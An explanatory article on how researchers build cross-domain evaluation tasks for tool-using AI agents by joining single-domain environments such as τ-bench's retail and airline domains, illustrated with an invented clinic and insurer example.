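# Building cross-domain tasks from single-domain agent environments for tool-use evaluation

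## What a single-domain environment is and what a cross-domain task adds

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that can act on other software as well as write text. It acts by calling tools, which are functions that read or change a service's records, for example to look up a reservation or cancel an order. To test how well an agent does this, researchers usually build an agent environment, a simulated service with invented customers, rather than use the systems of a real airline or hospital. They then give the agent a task to complete in that environment.

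Most of these environments simulate a single service area, or domain, such as a shop, an airline or a phone company. People's errands often involve more than one. For example, someone who wants an insurer to reimburse them for a doctor's appointment needs the clinic's records to fill in the insurer's form. A cross-domain task is a single request that an agent cannot complete without tools from at least two domains. Researchers now make such tasks by joining single-domain environments, usually through a person who has records in each.

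### The parts of a single-domain environment

Much of the later work starts from the design of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that first appeared in June 2024. Its two domains, retail and airline, have the same structure.

The state of the environment is a database. In retail, it holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. One order includes a blue steel water bottle that Mei Davis bought for $54.04. The agent can access the database only through tools, which are Python functions. Seven of the 15 retail tools write to the database, for example to return items from a delivered order. The same call on the same database always has the same effect, so a researcher can reset the database and run the task again.

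The policy is a document of rules that the agent receives at the start. Code enforces some of these rules. For example, if the agent tries to use a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. The agent has to apply other rules itself. The airline's baggage allowance varies with membership status and cabin class, so before the agent fills in the booking, it has to work out how many bags the customer must pay for.

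A second language model plays the customer, following private instructions that describe the customer's identity and goals. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who is "in debt and sad today, but very brief." She wants to return the water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money. The model playing her has access to the conversation but not to the agent's tool calls. Yao and colleagues ran trials and rewrote each set of instructions until they were confident that only one final database could be correct.

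That work makes the scoring simple. When the conversation ends, code compares the database with the one a correct agent would have left. For some tasks, it also searches the agent's messages for facts the user asked for, in this case the two possible savings, 54.04 and 41.64. The score is 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise. The agent may look things up in any order and phrase its replies as it likes.

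The check misses some failures. An agent might issue the return without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the policy but leaves the database correct. Tasks in which the agent should change nothing are a bigger problem, because an agent can pass them by doing nothing. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail ones.

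Single-domain tasks can already require several hops, which are steps whose input the agent must find in an earlier step. In one airline task, a customer wants to change the destination of a flight. The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids it to modify. The record also shows that the customer booked 21 hours ago, and the agent may cancel a ticket within 24 hours of booking and book another. The agent had to read the record before it could offer this, but every fact it needed was in the airline's own database and rules.

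*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept the retail and airline domains and added a telecom domain in which the user also has tools. A customer whose mobile data has stopped working can switch off airplane mode on a simulated phone, while the agent can enable roaming from the company's side. A program assembles the telecom tasks from small faults, each with code that causes it, the tool calls that fix it and a test that checks it is gone. Combining faults from 15 groups produced 2,285 tasks, and the researchers selected 114 of them for a balanced test set. These tasks are composite, but each takes place within one phone service. Retail, airline and telecom each have their own database, tools and tasks, and an agent rebooking a flight never needs information from the retail domain.

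Agents have become much better at these errands. In the original experiments, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline ones. In *𝜏³-Bench*, a 2026 extension by Sierra, the company that developed the series, text agents with reasoning reach about 85%. *tau2-bench*, an entry by the Stanford lab AIMS, now lists the second version as saturated. A single domain can still be hard. Sierra also added a banking domain in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents, and the best model at release completed only about a quarter of its tasks. So a builder who only wants a harder test can make one inside a single service. Joining services tests whether an agent can take a fact from one set of records and use it correctly in another.

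### A clinic and an insurer

Builders often package each domain as a Model Context Protocol server. The protocol is an open standard for connecting language-model applications to outside data and tools. A server is a program that offers the application functions to run (tools), data to read (resources) and message templates (prompts). *AgentSkiller* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) builds all its domains this way.

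Suppose there are two such servers, one for a clinic and one for a health insurer, and the simulated date is 20 March. All the details are invented.

| | Clinic | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Patient P-17, Ana Ruiz; visit V-204, completed on 3 March and billed at $240 | Member M-88, Ana Ruiz; her plan, which pays 80%; no claims yet |
| Tools | Find patient, list visits, send receipt, book visit | Find member, read plan, change address, file claim |
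| Policy | Send receipts only for completed visits | Accept claims only within 30 days of the visit |

Ana is a shared entity, meaning a person or thing with records in two or more of the joined domains. Her numbers differ between the two databases, as they would in real life.

Her first request is "Please send me the receipt for my last visit." The agent finds her patient number, uses it to list her visits, and then uses the visit number to send the receipt. This takes two hops, both inside the clinic.

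Another day she writes: "Book me a check-up for next Tuesday, and change my address with the insurer to 14 Elm Street." The agent now needs both servers, so this is a cross-domain task in the minimal sense. But neither errand depends on anything the agent learns from the other, so two agents could do one each without communicating.

Then she writes, "Please claim my last clinic visit on my insurance." A claim needs a date and an amount, and Ana has given neither. The agent has to find the date (3 March) and the amount ($240) in the clinic's records and enter them at the insurer, which will then owe her $192. This move from a step in one domain to a step in another is a cross-domain hop. The date also determines whether Ana can claim at all, because the insurer's 30-day limit runs from the visit.

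The hop would disappear if Ana wrote "I paid $240 on 3 March, please claim it", because the agent could then file the claim without opening the clinic's records. The task-writing rules in *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several websites, exclude such requests. They require the agent to obtain, during the task, any information it carries from one site to another, and they say that removing any one site should make the task impossible.

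Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Davinci-Tool*. They want joined domains to have "explicit entity, state, or policy relationships rather than unrelated tool collections". In one of their tasks, the agent uses the content of a note about a vendor call to update a reminder on a phone. The cross-domain examples in their dataset contain about twice as much text as the single-domain examples from the same pipeline, but average only about one more tool call (7.0 against 5.9).

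### The formal picture

Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossEnv*, put this into mathematical form. Each environment has a state, a set of tools, a set of possible observations (whatever the tools can return) and an execution function $F$, which is the code that runs a call. The joint state at step $t$ is simply the list of the separate states:

$$\mathbf{s}_t = \left(s_t^{(1)}, \dots, s_t^{(n)}\right)$$

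A tool call specifies an environment $i$, a tool $f$ and the arguments $x$. It returns an observation $o_t$ to the agent and can change the state of environment $i$ only:

$$\left(s_{t+1}^{(i)},\, o_t\right) = F_i\left(s_t^{(i)}, (f, x)\right), \qquad s_{t+1}^{(j)} = s_t^{(j)} \;\text{ for every } j \neq i$$

The right-hand part makes a cross-domain hop a test of the agent. When the agent reads Ana's visit, nothing changes at the insurer. The price can reach the claim only if the agent finds it in an earlier output and copies it into a later call. Real services are sometimes linked, and if the clinic billed the insurer directly, Ana's agent would not need to copy the price.

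A task is then a bundle of five things:

$$\text{task} = \left(\mathcal{E},\, I,\, \mathbf{s}_0,\, A^*,\, C\right)$$

For Ana's claim, the set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ contains the clinic and the insurer, and the instruction $I$ is her one-sentence request. In the initial state $\mathbf{s}_0$ the visit is on file and the claim does not exist. The reference trajectory $A^*$ is a sequence of tool calls known to complete the task: find the patient, list her visits, find the member, read the plan, file the claim. The last item, $C$, is a set of verification rules, small pieces of code that each return 1 or 0. An agent that takes the actions $A$ completes the task only if every rule returns 1:

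$$c\left(O_A, \mathbf{s}_T\right) = 1 \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

Here $O_A$ is everything the agent observed during the task, including any replies from the user, and $\mathbf{s}_T$ is the final joint state. Sensible rules for Ana's task would require exactly one new claim, under her member number, with the date and full price of the visit, and no change to the clinic's records. An agent would fail if it confused the insurer's payment with the clinic's bill and claimed 192 dollars. An agent could look up the member before the patient and still pass, because it does not have to follow the reference trajectory.

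Yu and colleagues define a cross-environment task more strictly than the bare definition does. Besides using tools from two environments, the task must either use information from one to guide actions in another or require the combined results to meet some constraint. Ana's check-up and change of address would therefore not qualify. A joint constraint will often create a hop anyway. For example, if a flight and a hotel have to fit one budget, the price of the flight determines how much is left for the hotel.

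### Why evaluators want such tasks, and who else does

The main argument for cross-domain tasks comes from customer service, where real requests often span several services, actions depend on one another, and an early mistake can spoil later steps (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, *T1-Bench*, 2026). An agent might handle flights and hotels well separately but book the hotel for the wrong night when a trip needs both, and separate tests of each service would not reveal this. *T1-Bench*, which comes from the bank Capital One, has 11 single-domain settings and 14 that combine them, all with the same set of users.

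*VitaBench* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) adds that an agent in a joined world has to move between contexts and choose from more tools. Its three domains (delivery, in-store services and travel) have between 20 and 38 tools each, and the joined version has 66. Its comparison of earlier benchmarks lists neither of the first two versions in Sierra's series as having tasks that cross scenarios. Having more tools to choose from does make a task harder, but it would also make Ana's two unrelated errands harder. A task requires a cross-domain hop only when a step in one domain depends on a step in another.

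Much of the published method comes from people who wanted to train agents. An environment that resets and scores itself can be used for both training and benchmarking, since a benchmark reports the score and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) uses it to adjust the model. An employee of a startup that builds environments told the research group Epoch AI that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarking by perhaps 10 to 20 times. Yu et al. and Yuan et al. wrote their pipelines for training, and Sun et al. present theirs as a source of both training data and benchmarks.

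A pipeline's original purpose can still affect which tasks it produces. Yu and colleagues keep a task only if an agent completes it in at least two of five attempts. That is reasonable for training, since a model learns little from a task it never completes. If used to build a benchmark, the same filter would remove broken tasks, but it would also remove valid tasks that were too hard for the filtering agent, which are the most likely to separate the best agents from the rest.

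## Choosing which domains to join and which entities they share

Someone who wants a single test can choose an obvious pair by hand, such as Ana's clinic and insurer. A builder who wants thousands of tasks starts from hundreds of domains, and 300 domains make 44,850 possible pairs. Most of those pairs have no errand that would involve both domains, so a program has to find the ones in which a customer might need both services, preferably those in which one service requires something that only the other can supply.

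Three research pipelines published in 2026 automatically choose which domains to join and which entities they share, then build the joined environments and their tasks. AgentSkiller (Sun and colleagues at Baidu and three universities, February) connects domains through people. Davinci-Tool (Yuan and colleagues at the Shanghai Innovation Institute and three universities, October) rates how well domains fit together. CrossEnv (Yu and colleagues at Alibaba and two Beijing universities, November) connects services through any type of entity they share.

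| Pipeline | Starting material | Cross-domain output |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSkiller (Sun and colleagues) | 15 seed domains, expanded to 300 | 5,581 training examples |
| Davinci-Tool (Yuan and colleagues) | 191 domains in 19 categories | 246 joined environments, 8,545 training examples |
| CrossEnv (Yu and colleagues) | 1,483 public services and skill documents | 51,566 candidate tasks from a pool of 100 environments, 2,154 finished tasks used in training |

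Yu and colleagues use "domain" more broadly, for ten business areas such as travel and finance. Flight booking and hotel booking both belong to travel, but each has its own database and tools, so a task that depends on both is cross-domain in the same sense as Ana's claim.

### Where one domain ends

AgentSkiller starts with broad industries such as healthcare, finance and manufacturing. A language model proposes new domains in batches of 20 until the list reaches 300, and a program discards duplicates. To avoid near-copies, the instructions give the model several ways to find new domains. It can move from one industry to related ones (hotels to airlines and car rental), from an industry to a specialty within it (healthcare to dental services), from one stage to a later one (a job search to the new employee's first weeks), or from an organization to its internal operations (a hospital to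 nurse scheduling). It can also combine two industries, such as healthcare and finance to get medical billing.

Whether a task counts as cross-domain depends partly on how the builder divides the domains. If one medical-billing database held both visits and claims, an agent would take the same steps to file Ana's claim but would stay within a single domain.

Yuan and colleagues often define domains narrowly. In one of their joined environments, a product inventory, a promotions system and an order system are separate domains, whereas the retail domain of *τ-bench* keeps products and orders in one database. Of their 246 joined environments, 129 stay within a single category, such as healthcare or e-commerce. The number of domains in a task therefore doesn't reliably show how different the services are.

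CrossEnv bases more of its domain boundaries on existing software. Yu and colleagues collected 801 Model Context Protocol servers from Smithery, a public directory, and 682 skill documents, which are written procedures for agents. For each server or document, a research agent gathers documentation and data, and a second agent organizes them into a database.

### Linking domains through people

Once AgentSkiller has its 300 domains, it identifies entity types, the kinds of things that services keep records of. One prompt gives the language model the whole list of domains, so the model can find types that two domains both need. For example, servers in cloud computing and IT management have much in common, so one definition can cover both.

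Sun and colleagues set three conditions for an entity type. It must be specific enough to have useful attributes but general enough to appear in related domains. Student meets both conditions, while Person is too generic and MiddleSchoolStudent too narrow. An entity type must also be able to exist on its own. An enrollment exists only if there is a student and a course to connect, so AgentSkiller treats Enrollment as a relationship and leaves it for a later step.

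Finally, a type must mean the same thing in every domain, which rules out TicketType. An airline might use it to distinguish economy from business class, while a support desk might use it to distinguish billing problems from login failures. A program that matched types by name would wrongly join the two services.

The ban on Person can also leave two services with no type in common, even when they share customers. For example, a hotel's customers may have the type Guest and an airline's the type Passenger. Yu and colleagues allow Person, and in their travel example it helps connect flight, hotel and restaurant services.

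AgentSkiller then builds a graph of links between entity types. For each type of person, such as Patient or Employee, the language model judges which other types are relevant to that person in any plausible setting. A ticket is relevant to a passenger, so the graph links them. Every link starts from a person, which gives the graph a hub-and-spoke structure and reduces the number of pairs to judge. If 10 of 100 types were people, the model would judge 990 pairs, against 9,900 if links could start from any type. But the graph has no direct link from a product to the warehouse that stores it, because neither is a person. Sun and colleagues justify the design with the hypothesis that business services revolve around the people who use them.

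To design a service, AgentSkiller takes one type of person as the core and picks some of its neighbors in the graph. The core person is also the user who talks to the agent. The database must follow a star schema, in which every relationship table includes the core person's identifier and no relationship refers to another relationship. For example, an enrollment table can contain a student number and a course number. A tuition refund table could also contain the student number, but it could not point to a particular enrollment.

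Two services with the same core entity are easy to join because every relationship in either service links directly to it. Sun and colleagues give almost the same example as Ana's, in which a patient books a medical appointment and then files an insurance claim, so the patient would be the core entity of both services.

The visit is harder to classify. It cannot exist without a patient, so it looks like a relationship, and the star-schema rule would then prevent a claim from referring to visit V-204. The claim could still have a date and an amount, but the database would not link them to the visit they came from. However, Sun and colleagues also list Appointment, like Course, as a resource that people use. If the visit counts as a resource, a claim can refer to it. The language model has to classify such cases, and its choice determines whether the pipeline records that claims depend on visits.

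### Linking domains through any shared type

CrossEnv draws a graph for each environment in which the points are entity types and the arrows are things that tools can do. In the hotel service, the tool that reserves a room gives an arrow from Person to Hotel, and the tool that searches for hotels gives an arrow from City to Hotel. If environment $i$ has the types $V_i$ and the arrows $R_i$, the merged graph has

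$$V^{\times} = \bigcup_i V_i, \qquad R^{\times} = \bigcup_i \{(i, r) : r \in R_i\}$$

The first part means that City appears only once, even if five services use it. The second part keeps a label $i$ on every arrow, so the program can still identify which service can reserve a room. To add a service later, a builder only has to draw that service's graph and attach it at any type it shares with the rest.

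The program then samples connected pieces of the merged graph that cover at least two environments. A connection of this kind can be trivial. A weather service and a property agency both deal with cities, but few people need a forecast in order to sell a flat. Yu and colleagues therefore filter the samples in three ways:

- **Entity relationship:** the operations can involve the same objects.
- **Complementary operations:** creating, reading, updating and deleting records can form a coherent workflow across the services.
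- **Business relevance:** the capabilities naturally belong in one task.

Each remaining combination gets an objective, which specifies which actions must use results from another environment and what the combined results must satisfy. Much of the dependence between environments comes from this step. In the travel example, the shared types Person and City show only that the three services could work together, while the objective makes the restaurant reservation depend on when the flight lands and where the hotel is.

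This method produces 51,566 candidate combinations. A pool of 100 environments has only 4,950 pairs, so most candidates must come from larger groups or from different uses of the same services. Because the candidates reuse the same environments, building those environments takes an average of about 4,000 tokens (fragments of text that a model reads or writes) per candidate, not counting the tokens needed to turn a candidate into a finished task.

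### Rating how well domains fit together

For each domain, Davinci-Tool finds similar domains by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It then uses an affinity rubric to assess whether two domains' functions are compatible and how their records could be related.

The rating matters because similar services are not necessarily useful together. Two hospitals' appointment systems would have almost the same description, but a patient seldom needs both for one errand. A patient is much more likely to need a clinic and an insurer together, even though their descriptions are less similar.

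The resulting relations form another graph, and the pipeline takes bounded random walks through it. Each walk starts at one domain, moves at random between linked domains and stops within a set limit. One walk might go from the clinic to the insurer to a bank. Even if the clinic and the bank aren't directly linked, the three domains could support a single task in which a visit leads to a claim and the claim leads to a payment.

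Of the 246 environments that Yuan and colleagues kept, 77 join two domains, 124 join three and 45 join four. They use 188 of the 191 domains, though some were much easier to place than others. A domain appears in 3.7 joined environments on average, but the average is 5.6 for the eight domains in productivity and personal information and 1.8 for the five in transport and mobility. The 30 clinical healthcare domains account for 115 of the 706 appearances, and the five insurance domains account for 16. The most common combination of categories is clinical healthcare with personal health and wellness, which occurs in 17 environments.

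Davinci-Tool first chooses the domains, then decides what they share. For each group, it defines the user's role, the shared entities, the fields that link their records and any rules that apply across the services. This order allows connections that a search for shared types could miss. For example, in the task that updates a phone reminder from a note, the reminder service does not need its own record of the note.

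A group of domains may look promising but turn out to have nothing to exchange. The affinity rubric considers possible dependencies, but the pipeline still has to write a task that uses one.

### A shared person or a shared thing

Domains are easy to link through a person because nearly every service keeps a record of its customers. The link is also always plausible, since anyone may do business with two companies.

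For the same reasons, a shared person does little to narrow the choice. If all 300 domains have customers, and any customer can use any service, all 44,850 pairs of domains qualify. The builder needs other evidence that two services belong in one errand. Sun and colleagues choose pairs by their "semantic relationship", but do not explain how they measure it.

Two errands can also have only the person in common, as in Ana's request for a check-up and a change of address. AgentSkiller's definition of a joined task would allow this, because it requires a sequence of tool calls from each domain and a description of the user's motive, but no value that passes between the sequences. The pipeline can still create a dependency, for example with a rule that a customer may pay only after a booking is confirmed.

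Identity sometimes does require a hop between domains. Suppose the clinic's file contains Ana's insurance number, M-88, and the insurer can find members only by number. The agent must then read the number at the clinic before it can look her up at the insurer. But if the insurer's tool also accepts her name, which the agent already knows, the hop is unnecessary.

A shared thing is more useful because it can supply a value that constrains the next step. The city where a flight lands determines where to look for a hotel, the product in an order determines which stock level to check, and the total on an invoice determines how much to pay. But such links are rarer, and they need more checking because two services can share a type even when no sensible task uses both.

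The *CompoWorld* pipeline (September 2026) combines services that can each run alone, linking them through causal dependencies chosen for each task. It requires tasks to contain "meaningful cross-service dependencies", so a shared customer would not be enough. Requiring such dependencies does not guarantee them, however. Yuan and colleagues also wanted explicit relationships between domains, but they detected information passing between domains in only a small minority of the trajectories they measured.

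If the clinic and the insurer share only the Person type, a program can connect any clinic tool that involves a patient to any insurer tool that involves a member. By that rule, booking a check-up and changing an address is as valid a combination as listing visits and filing a claim.

Suppose the merged graph also contains Visit. The clinic's tool for listing visits has an arrow from Person to Visit. The insurer has no table of visits, but CrossEnv extracts types from tool descriptions as well as databases. If the claim tool's description mentions the date and cost of a visit, the program can add an arrow from Visit to Claim. The two arrows then form a path from Ana through her visit to the claim.

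CrossEnv's filters would probably also distinguish between the two requests. Both involve Ana, so both pass the entity-relationship test. But in one request, the check-up and the address change are separate updates, and neither helps complete the other. In the other request, the claim needs a record that the clinic's tool reads, and people do file claims after seeing a doctor.

It is best to link two domains through both a shared person and a shared value. The shared person makes the errand plausible and establishes whose records the agent should use. To find a shared value, the builder can look for one that a tool in one domain returns and a tool in the other needs as an argument. In Ana's claim, the date and the $240 are such values. The check-up and the address change have no such value, so the builder should reject that combination even though it is realistic.

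### Shared types and shared records

Two services share a type if both store the same kind of thing. They share a record only if both have one for the same particular person or thing. A clinic and an insurer might both store people, but if none of the clinic's patients are members of the insurer, none can file a claim there. Likewise, a flight service and a hotel service can both store cities, but an agent can't plan a trip to Lisbon if all the hotels are in Porto.

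CrossEnv's merged graph contains only types. Yu and colleagues choose the specific people, cities and hotels later, when they build each task. One connection between types can therefore support many tasks with different records, but the graph does not guarantee that suitable records already exist.

The builder also needs a way to tell that two records describe the same person or thing. Ana Ruiz is P-17 at the clinic and M-88 at the insurer, and only her name connects the two records. That works as long as neither service has another Ana Ruiz. In the shop that Yuan and colleagues assembled from three domains, the inventory and order systems find a product by its product ID, while the promotions system uses a stock-keeping unit (SKU), a retailer's own product code. An agent cannot check whether an item in the inventory is on promotion unless something connects its ID to its SKU. Even matched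 records may conflict, as when two services give different addresses for the same hotel.

Some entities that connect two domains should start with a record in only one of them. A patient needs records at both the clinic and the insurer to use both services, but her visit should start with a record only at the clinic. If the insurer already had the visit's date and price, the agent could file the claim without consulting the clinic.

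## Merging databases, tools and rules into one consistent world

After choosing two domains and the entities they share, a builder has to make the domains' databases, tools and rules work together. The pipelines build each domain separately, so two domains may use the same name for different things, store different facts about the same hotel or have conflicting rules.

### Clashing names

In Sun and colleagues' method, much of the merge consists of copying both services' tables into one folder. Entity tables, such as the table of patients, keep their names because both services should refer to the same patients. Relationship tables get their server's name as a prefix. If a hospital and an insurer both have a table called UserLog, the merged folder contains one for each, and a program can still check whether a patient has records with both services.

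This works because AgentSkiller names every identifier after its entity type, so a patient's identifier is patient_id in every service. If the clinic and the insurer both used the type Patient, Ana would have one number instead of P-17 and M-88. That makes the merge safer, but the agent no longer has to work out that two records belong to the same person.

Yuan and colleagues rename more. Before merging domain $i$, their program applies a map $\pi_i$ that labels its tools, entity types, identifiers and attributes with the domain they came from. The merged state of $m$ domains is then

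$$s^{\text{cross}} = \left(\pi_1(s_1), \dots, \pi_m(s_m)\right)$$

This is the same list of separate states as before, except that no two parts can share a name. The program then checks that the merged environment starts correctly and that the tool descriptions are well formed.

Renaming solves only part of the problem, as their shop with separate inventory, promotions and order systems illustrates:

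| Domain | Function that finds a product | Some of its rules |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | get_product_by_id | Prices cannot be negative |
| Promotions | get_product_by_sku | A promotion applies only during its time window, to linked products and eligible customers |
| Orders | get_product_by_id | Stock must cover the quantity in the cart |

Two of the systems have functions with the same name, and a prefix is enough to distinguish the functions. But matching SKUs to product IDs requires linking fields, which connect a record in one domain to its counterpart in another.

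Stock is harder to keep consistent. The inventory system has a tool that updates a product's stock, while the order system checks stock before adding a product to a cart. The merge keeps each domain's code for carrying out tool calls. If each system stores its own count, the counts can match at the start and diverge as the agent works. For example, an agent could add 50 units to the inventory and still be unable to order them.

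Clashing tool names also cause trouble outside benchmarks. Microsoft Research's *Tool-space Interference*, an analysis of nearly 1,500 public Model Context Protocol servers, lists tool name collisions first among common problems. If an application keeps only the last tool registered under a name, a call can go to the wrong service without an error. Prefixes prevent this, but they also make the agent's choice easier, because a name like personal_get_note_by_id reveals the tool's domain.

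Two domains can also share a tool if it does the same thing in both. The three domains of *VitaBench* have 82 tools when counted separately, but 66 when merged. Both counts include 27 tools that change records, so the overlap is among tools that read data or serve general purposes.

### Conflicting facts

Yu and colleagues give the example of a hotel that has one address in a booking service and another in a navigation service. Checking either database alone would not reveal the problem. But an agent that books the hotel and then plans a route to it could send the traveler to the wrong place. A verifier that expects one address would also fail an agent that reasonably used the other.

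CrossEnv's merged graph cannot prevent this, because it contains only types, so Yu and colleagues align the data when they build each task. After choosing the people and places involved, they add records that one service lacks and resolve conflicts between services. They plan the starting data together with the reference trajectory, because each depends on the other. Any record that a tool has to read, change or delete must exist at the start or come from an earlier step.

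The starting databases must not contain records that the agent is supposed to create. If the insurer's database already contained Ana's claim, an agent could pass by doing nothing, as it can on some airline tasks in *τ-bench*. Or the insurer's tool might reject a correct agent's claim as a duplicate. Yuan and colleagues guard against the first problem by checking whether each goal is already true in the starting state and, if it is, revising or regenerating the task.

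Once the data and the plan are ready, Yu and colleagues run the planned steps. If a step fails, they revise the data and the plan and try again.

However, a builder should remove only accidental conflicts between records and keep those the task is about. When Ana asks to change her address with the insurer to 14 Elm Street, the clinic may already have the new address, but the insurer must still have the old one, or there would be nothing to change.

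Aligning data task by task also leaves records outside each task unchecked. Other hotels may still have two conflicting addresses even after the address of the hotel in the task has been fixed. This matters because a careful agent would compare several hotels before choosing one.

Yu and colleagues compared 11 earlier methods of generating tasks and found none that explicitly aligns data across environments. Their comparison did not include AgentSkiller or Davinci-Tool, which both take some steps to align data.

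### Sampling records or creating them

To find records on which a sequence of tool calls will work, Sun and colleagues sample from the existing database when the task is in one domain. A language model reads the tool sequence and the policy, then lists values that would block a later step, such as a "shipped" status on an order the task is to cancel. A second model writes a script that picks suitable records. The script starts with relationship tables, such as enrollments, because each enrollment leads to a student and a course that both exist.

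Suitable records become scarce when a task spans two domains. Suppose the clinic's database contains 1,000 visits. The agent needs a completed visit to send a receipt, and 800 qualify. It needs one from the last 30 days to file a claim, which leaves 80. If the builder generated the two databases separately, perhaps only one patient in 20 is also a member of the insurer, so about four visits remain. If half of those patients have already claimed, two remain. A third domain with a condition that one record in ten meets would probably leave none.

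Sun and colleagues therefore create new records for cross-domain tasks. A model works out what the tool sequence requires and writes a script that adds the necessary people, bookings or policies. Before running anything, the program checks that it has a value for every argument of every tool.

It also fixes the current time. Ana's claim for a visit on 3 March is valid on the simulated date, 20 March. If the environment used the real date, the same claim would fail from 3 April onward, and a correct agent would lose points.

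The program then backs up the database, adds the new records and runs the whole tool sequence. If every step works, it keeps the records and registers the task. If a step fails, it restores the backup, and a model uses the error log to correct the script. Without the backup, a failed attempt could leave Ana with an extra visit on 10 March, so "my last clinic visit" would lead to the wrong bill.

Successful attempts can cause the same problem, because their records stay in the database. If a later task gives Ana another visit, it changes the correct answer to her earlier request. A builder can avoid this by saving a separate starting state for each task or by using different people in each one.

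Records made for one task may be the only ones that fit it, which makes the agent's search too easy. *VitaBench* deliberately includes options that break one of the user's requirements. A typical task includes 5 to 20 service providers, and some tasks have more than 100 products, but only a handful of solutions are valid. For Ana's claim, a builder could add an older visit that is past the 30-day limit and another patient with a similar name.

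### Merging the rules

The two policies also need merging, and it helps to do this before creating records, because the rules determine which records a task needs. Sun and colleagues start with a policy for each domain. Each policy specifies what must be true before the agent uses a tool, which inputs are valid, when the service permits the action and what the action changes.

Even in one domain, language models write rules about data that the database does not contain. For example, a model might limit refunds to premium customers when the database has no field for premium status. Sun and colleagues give the model a summary of the database and instruct it to mention nothing else. A second model checks the policy against the database and corrects violations, including rules that use the real date instead of the simulated one.

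Two policies combined in one document can contradict each other. Sun and colleagues mention a strict privacy rule in one domain and a data-sharing requirement in the other. In Ana's case, the clinic might forbid the agent to disclose visit details to other organizations, while the insurer requires the date and cost of the visit. No agent could file the claim without breaking one of the rules.

A language model receives both policies, looks for conflicts and reconciles them. In Ana's case, it might let the agent share the date and cost of a visit when the patient has asked for a claim.

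The mediator also writes bridge rules, which govern how actions in one domain depend on the other. In Sun and colleagues' example, the agent may start a payment only after the booking system shows the booking as confirmed. Neither original policy could contain this rule, because neither domain had a record of the other. Because the rule sets the order of the steps, an agent that pays first and confirms afterward breaks the policy even if both databases end up correct.

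The mediator can make several mistakes. It might settle the privacy conflict by banning all disclosure, which would make every claim impossible. It might drop a restriction that a real clinic would require. Or it might write a bridge rule that is too broad, such as requiring a confirmed booking before any payment, even of an old bill. To limit such mistakes, AgentSkiller puts markers around the rules for each tool, so that a condition on one tool is not applied to another.

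Running the task will not necessarily expose a bad rule. AgentSkiller writes the code for each server before it merges the policies, and Sun and colleagues describe no later step that adds the bridge rules to that code. If a bridge rule against paying for unconfirmed bookings exists only in the policy document, the payment tool will still accept the payment. A rule that wrongly bans all claims would not stop the test run either, because the tool would still file one, but an agent that obeyed the policy would then fail the task. Sun and colleagues do not report how often the merged policies contain errors, so a builder using this method for a benchmark should have people read the bridge rules.

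Yuan and colleagues use a program to check that each cross-domain rule refers to entities, attributes and tools that exist in the merged environment. A model then judges whether the rules, user roles and links between records are consistent. The program can reliably catch a missing field, but checking whether a rule makes sense still depends on a model.

*VitaBench* has no domain policies to merge. Its builders put the rules in the tools, whose descriptions specify what must happen before a call and what should result from it. For example, an agent must look up an order's details before it can modify the order. A builder can therefore combine delivery and travel tools without reconciling two policy documents. According to the benchmark's conference abstract, this design allows flexible composition.

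This design suits rules that concern a single service. It is less suited to rules that apply across services. For example, a rule that a customer may pay only after a booking is confirmed would have to go in the payment tool's description, which would make that tool depend on the booking service. The design also doesn't test whether an agent can apply a written rule that no tool enforces, which is part of what *τ-bench* tests. A builder who wants to test that ability has to merge the policies.

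### Filling the database before writing any tasks

Most builders design an environment around the tasks they want agents to solve. According to *AgentMercury* (2026), they rarely construct one as a standalone world. In *E-Bench*, Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026) build standalone worlds for three products of the Chinese company Tencent: a game, a music service and a meeting application. They finish each database before writing any tasks for it.

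The method relies on foreign keys, which are fields that must contain the identifier of an existing record in another table. Every song, for example, must belong to an album, and every album to an artist. A program uses these dependencies to build a graph of the tables and work out an order in which to fill them. Artists come first, then albums, then songs, and later the entries that put songs in playlists.

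A language model writes the records but can add them only through insertion tools. If it assigns a song to an album that does not exist, the database rejects the record. When it fills a playlist, it must choose from songs already in the database. This rules out orphan records, which refer to entries that do not exist.

Foreign keys cannot catch every mistake. A meeting could end before it starts, or a playlist could have 12 songs and a stored count of 15. Zheng and colleagues therefore run scripts that check dates, totals and statuses and repair any errors. The three finished databases contain 76,317 rows in 41 tables, with 69 foreign-key relations.

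A model with full access to the database then explores it and writes about 100 tasks for each product. AgentSkiller works in the opposite order, starting with a tool sequence and then needing records that fit it. A task writer that starts from the data does not have to create a claimable visit for Ana, because it can search the 1,000 visits and write tasks about the two that qualify. However, two records support few distinct tasks, so the builder would need a larger database or more patients who are also members.

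Agents can also explore a finished database more freely, because its records are consistent beyond those that one task uses. But each of the three databases covers only one domain, and Zheng and colleagues leave cross-domain tasks for future work. The same method could generate a clinic's and an insurer's records together. The program would first create people, then their patient and membership records, then visits, and finally any past claims. It could use a visit's date and price to write the past claim, so the two would agree. This approach would be somewhat less flexible than CrossEnv, which aligns only the records that a task needs. To add a pharmacy later, the builder would have to fit its records to everything already in the database.

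### Merging Ana's clinic and insurer

For Ana's claim, suppose both servers call their lookup tool find_person. After the merge, the agent has clinic_find_person and insurer_find_person, and the tables have the same prefixes:

| Merged table | Ana's records at the start |
|---|---|
| clinic_patient | P-17, Ana Ruiz, born 9 May 1988 |
| clinic_visit | V-204, patient P-17, 3 March, completed, $240 |
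| insurer_member | M-88, Ana Ruiz, born 9 May 1988, plan pays 80% |
| insurer_claim | None |

The builder has added Ana Ruiz's date of birth to both databases, so the agent can match P-17 to M-88 even if someone else with the same name joins the insurer. The clock is fixed at 20 March, so the visit is 17 days old and within the 30-day limit.

The builder then adds one bridge rule: *File a claim only for a visit that the clinic lists as completed.* The clinic's table already has a field for visit status, so the rule does not depend on invented data. The insurer's tool cannot read that table, so the agent has to check the status itself before filing the claim.

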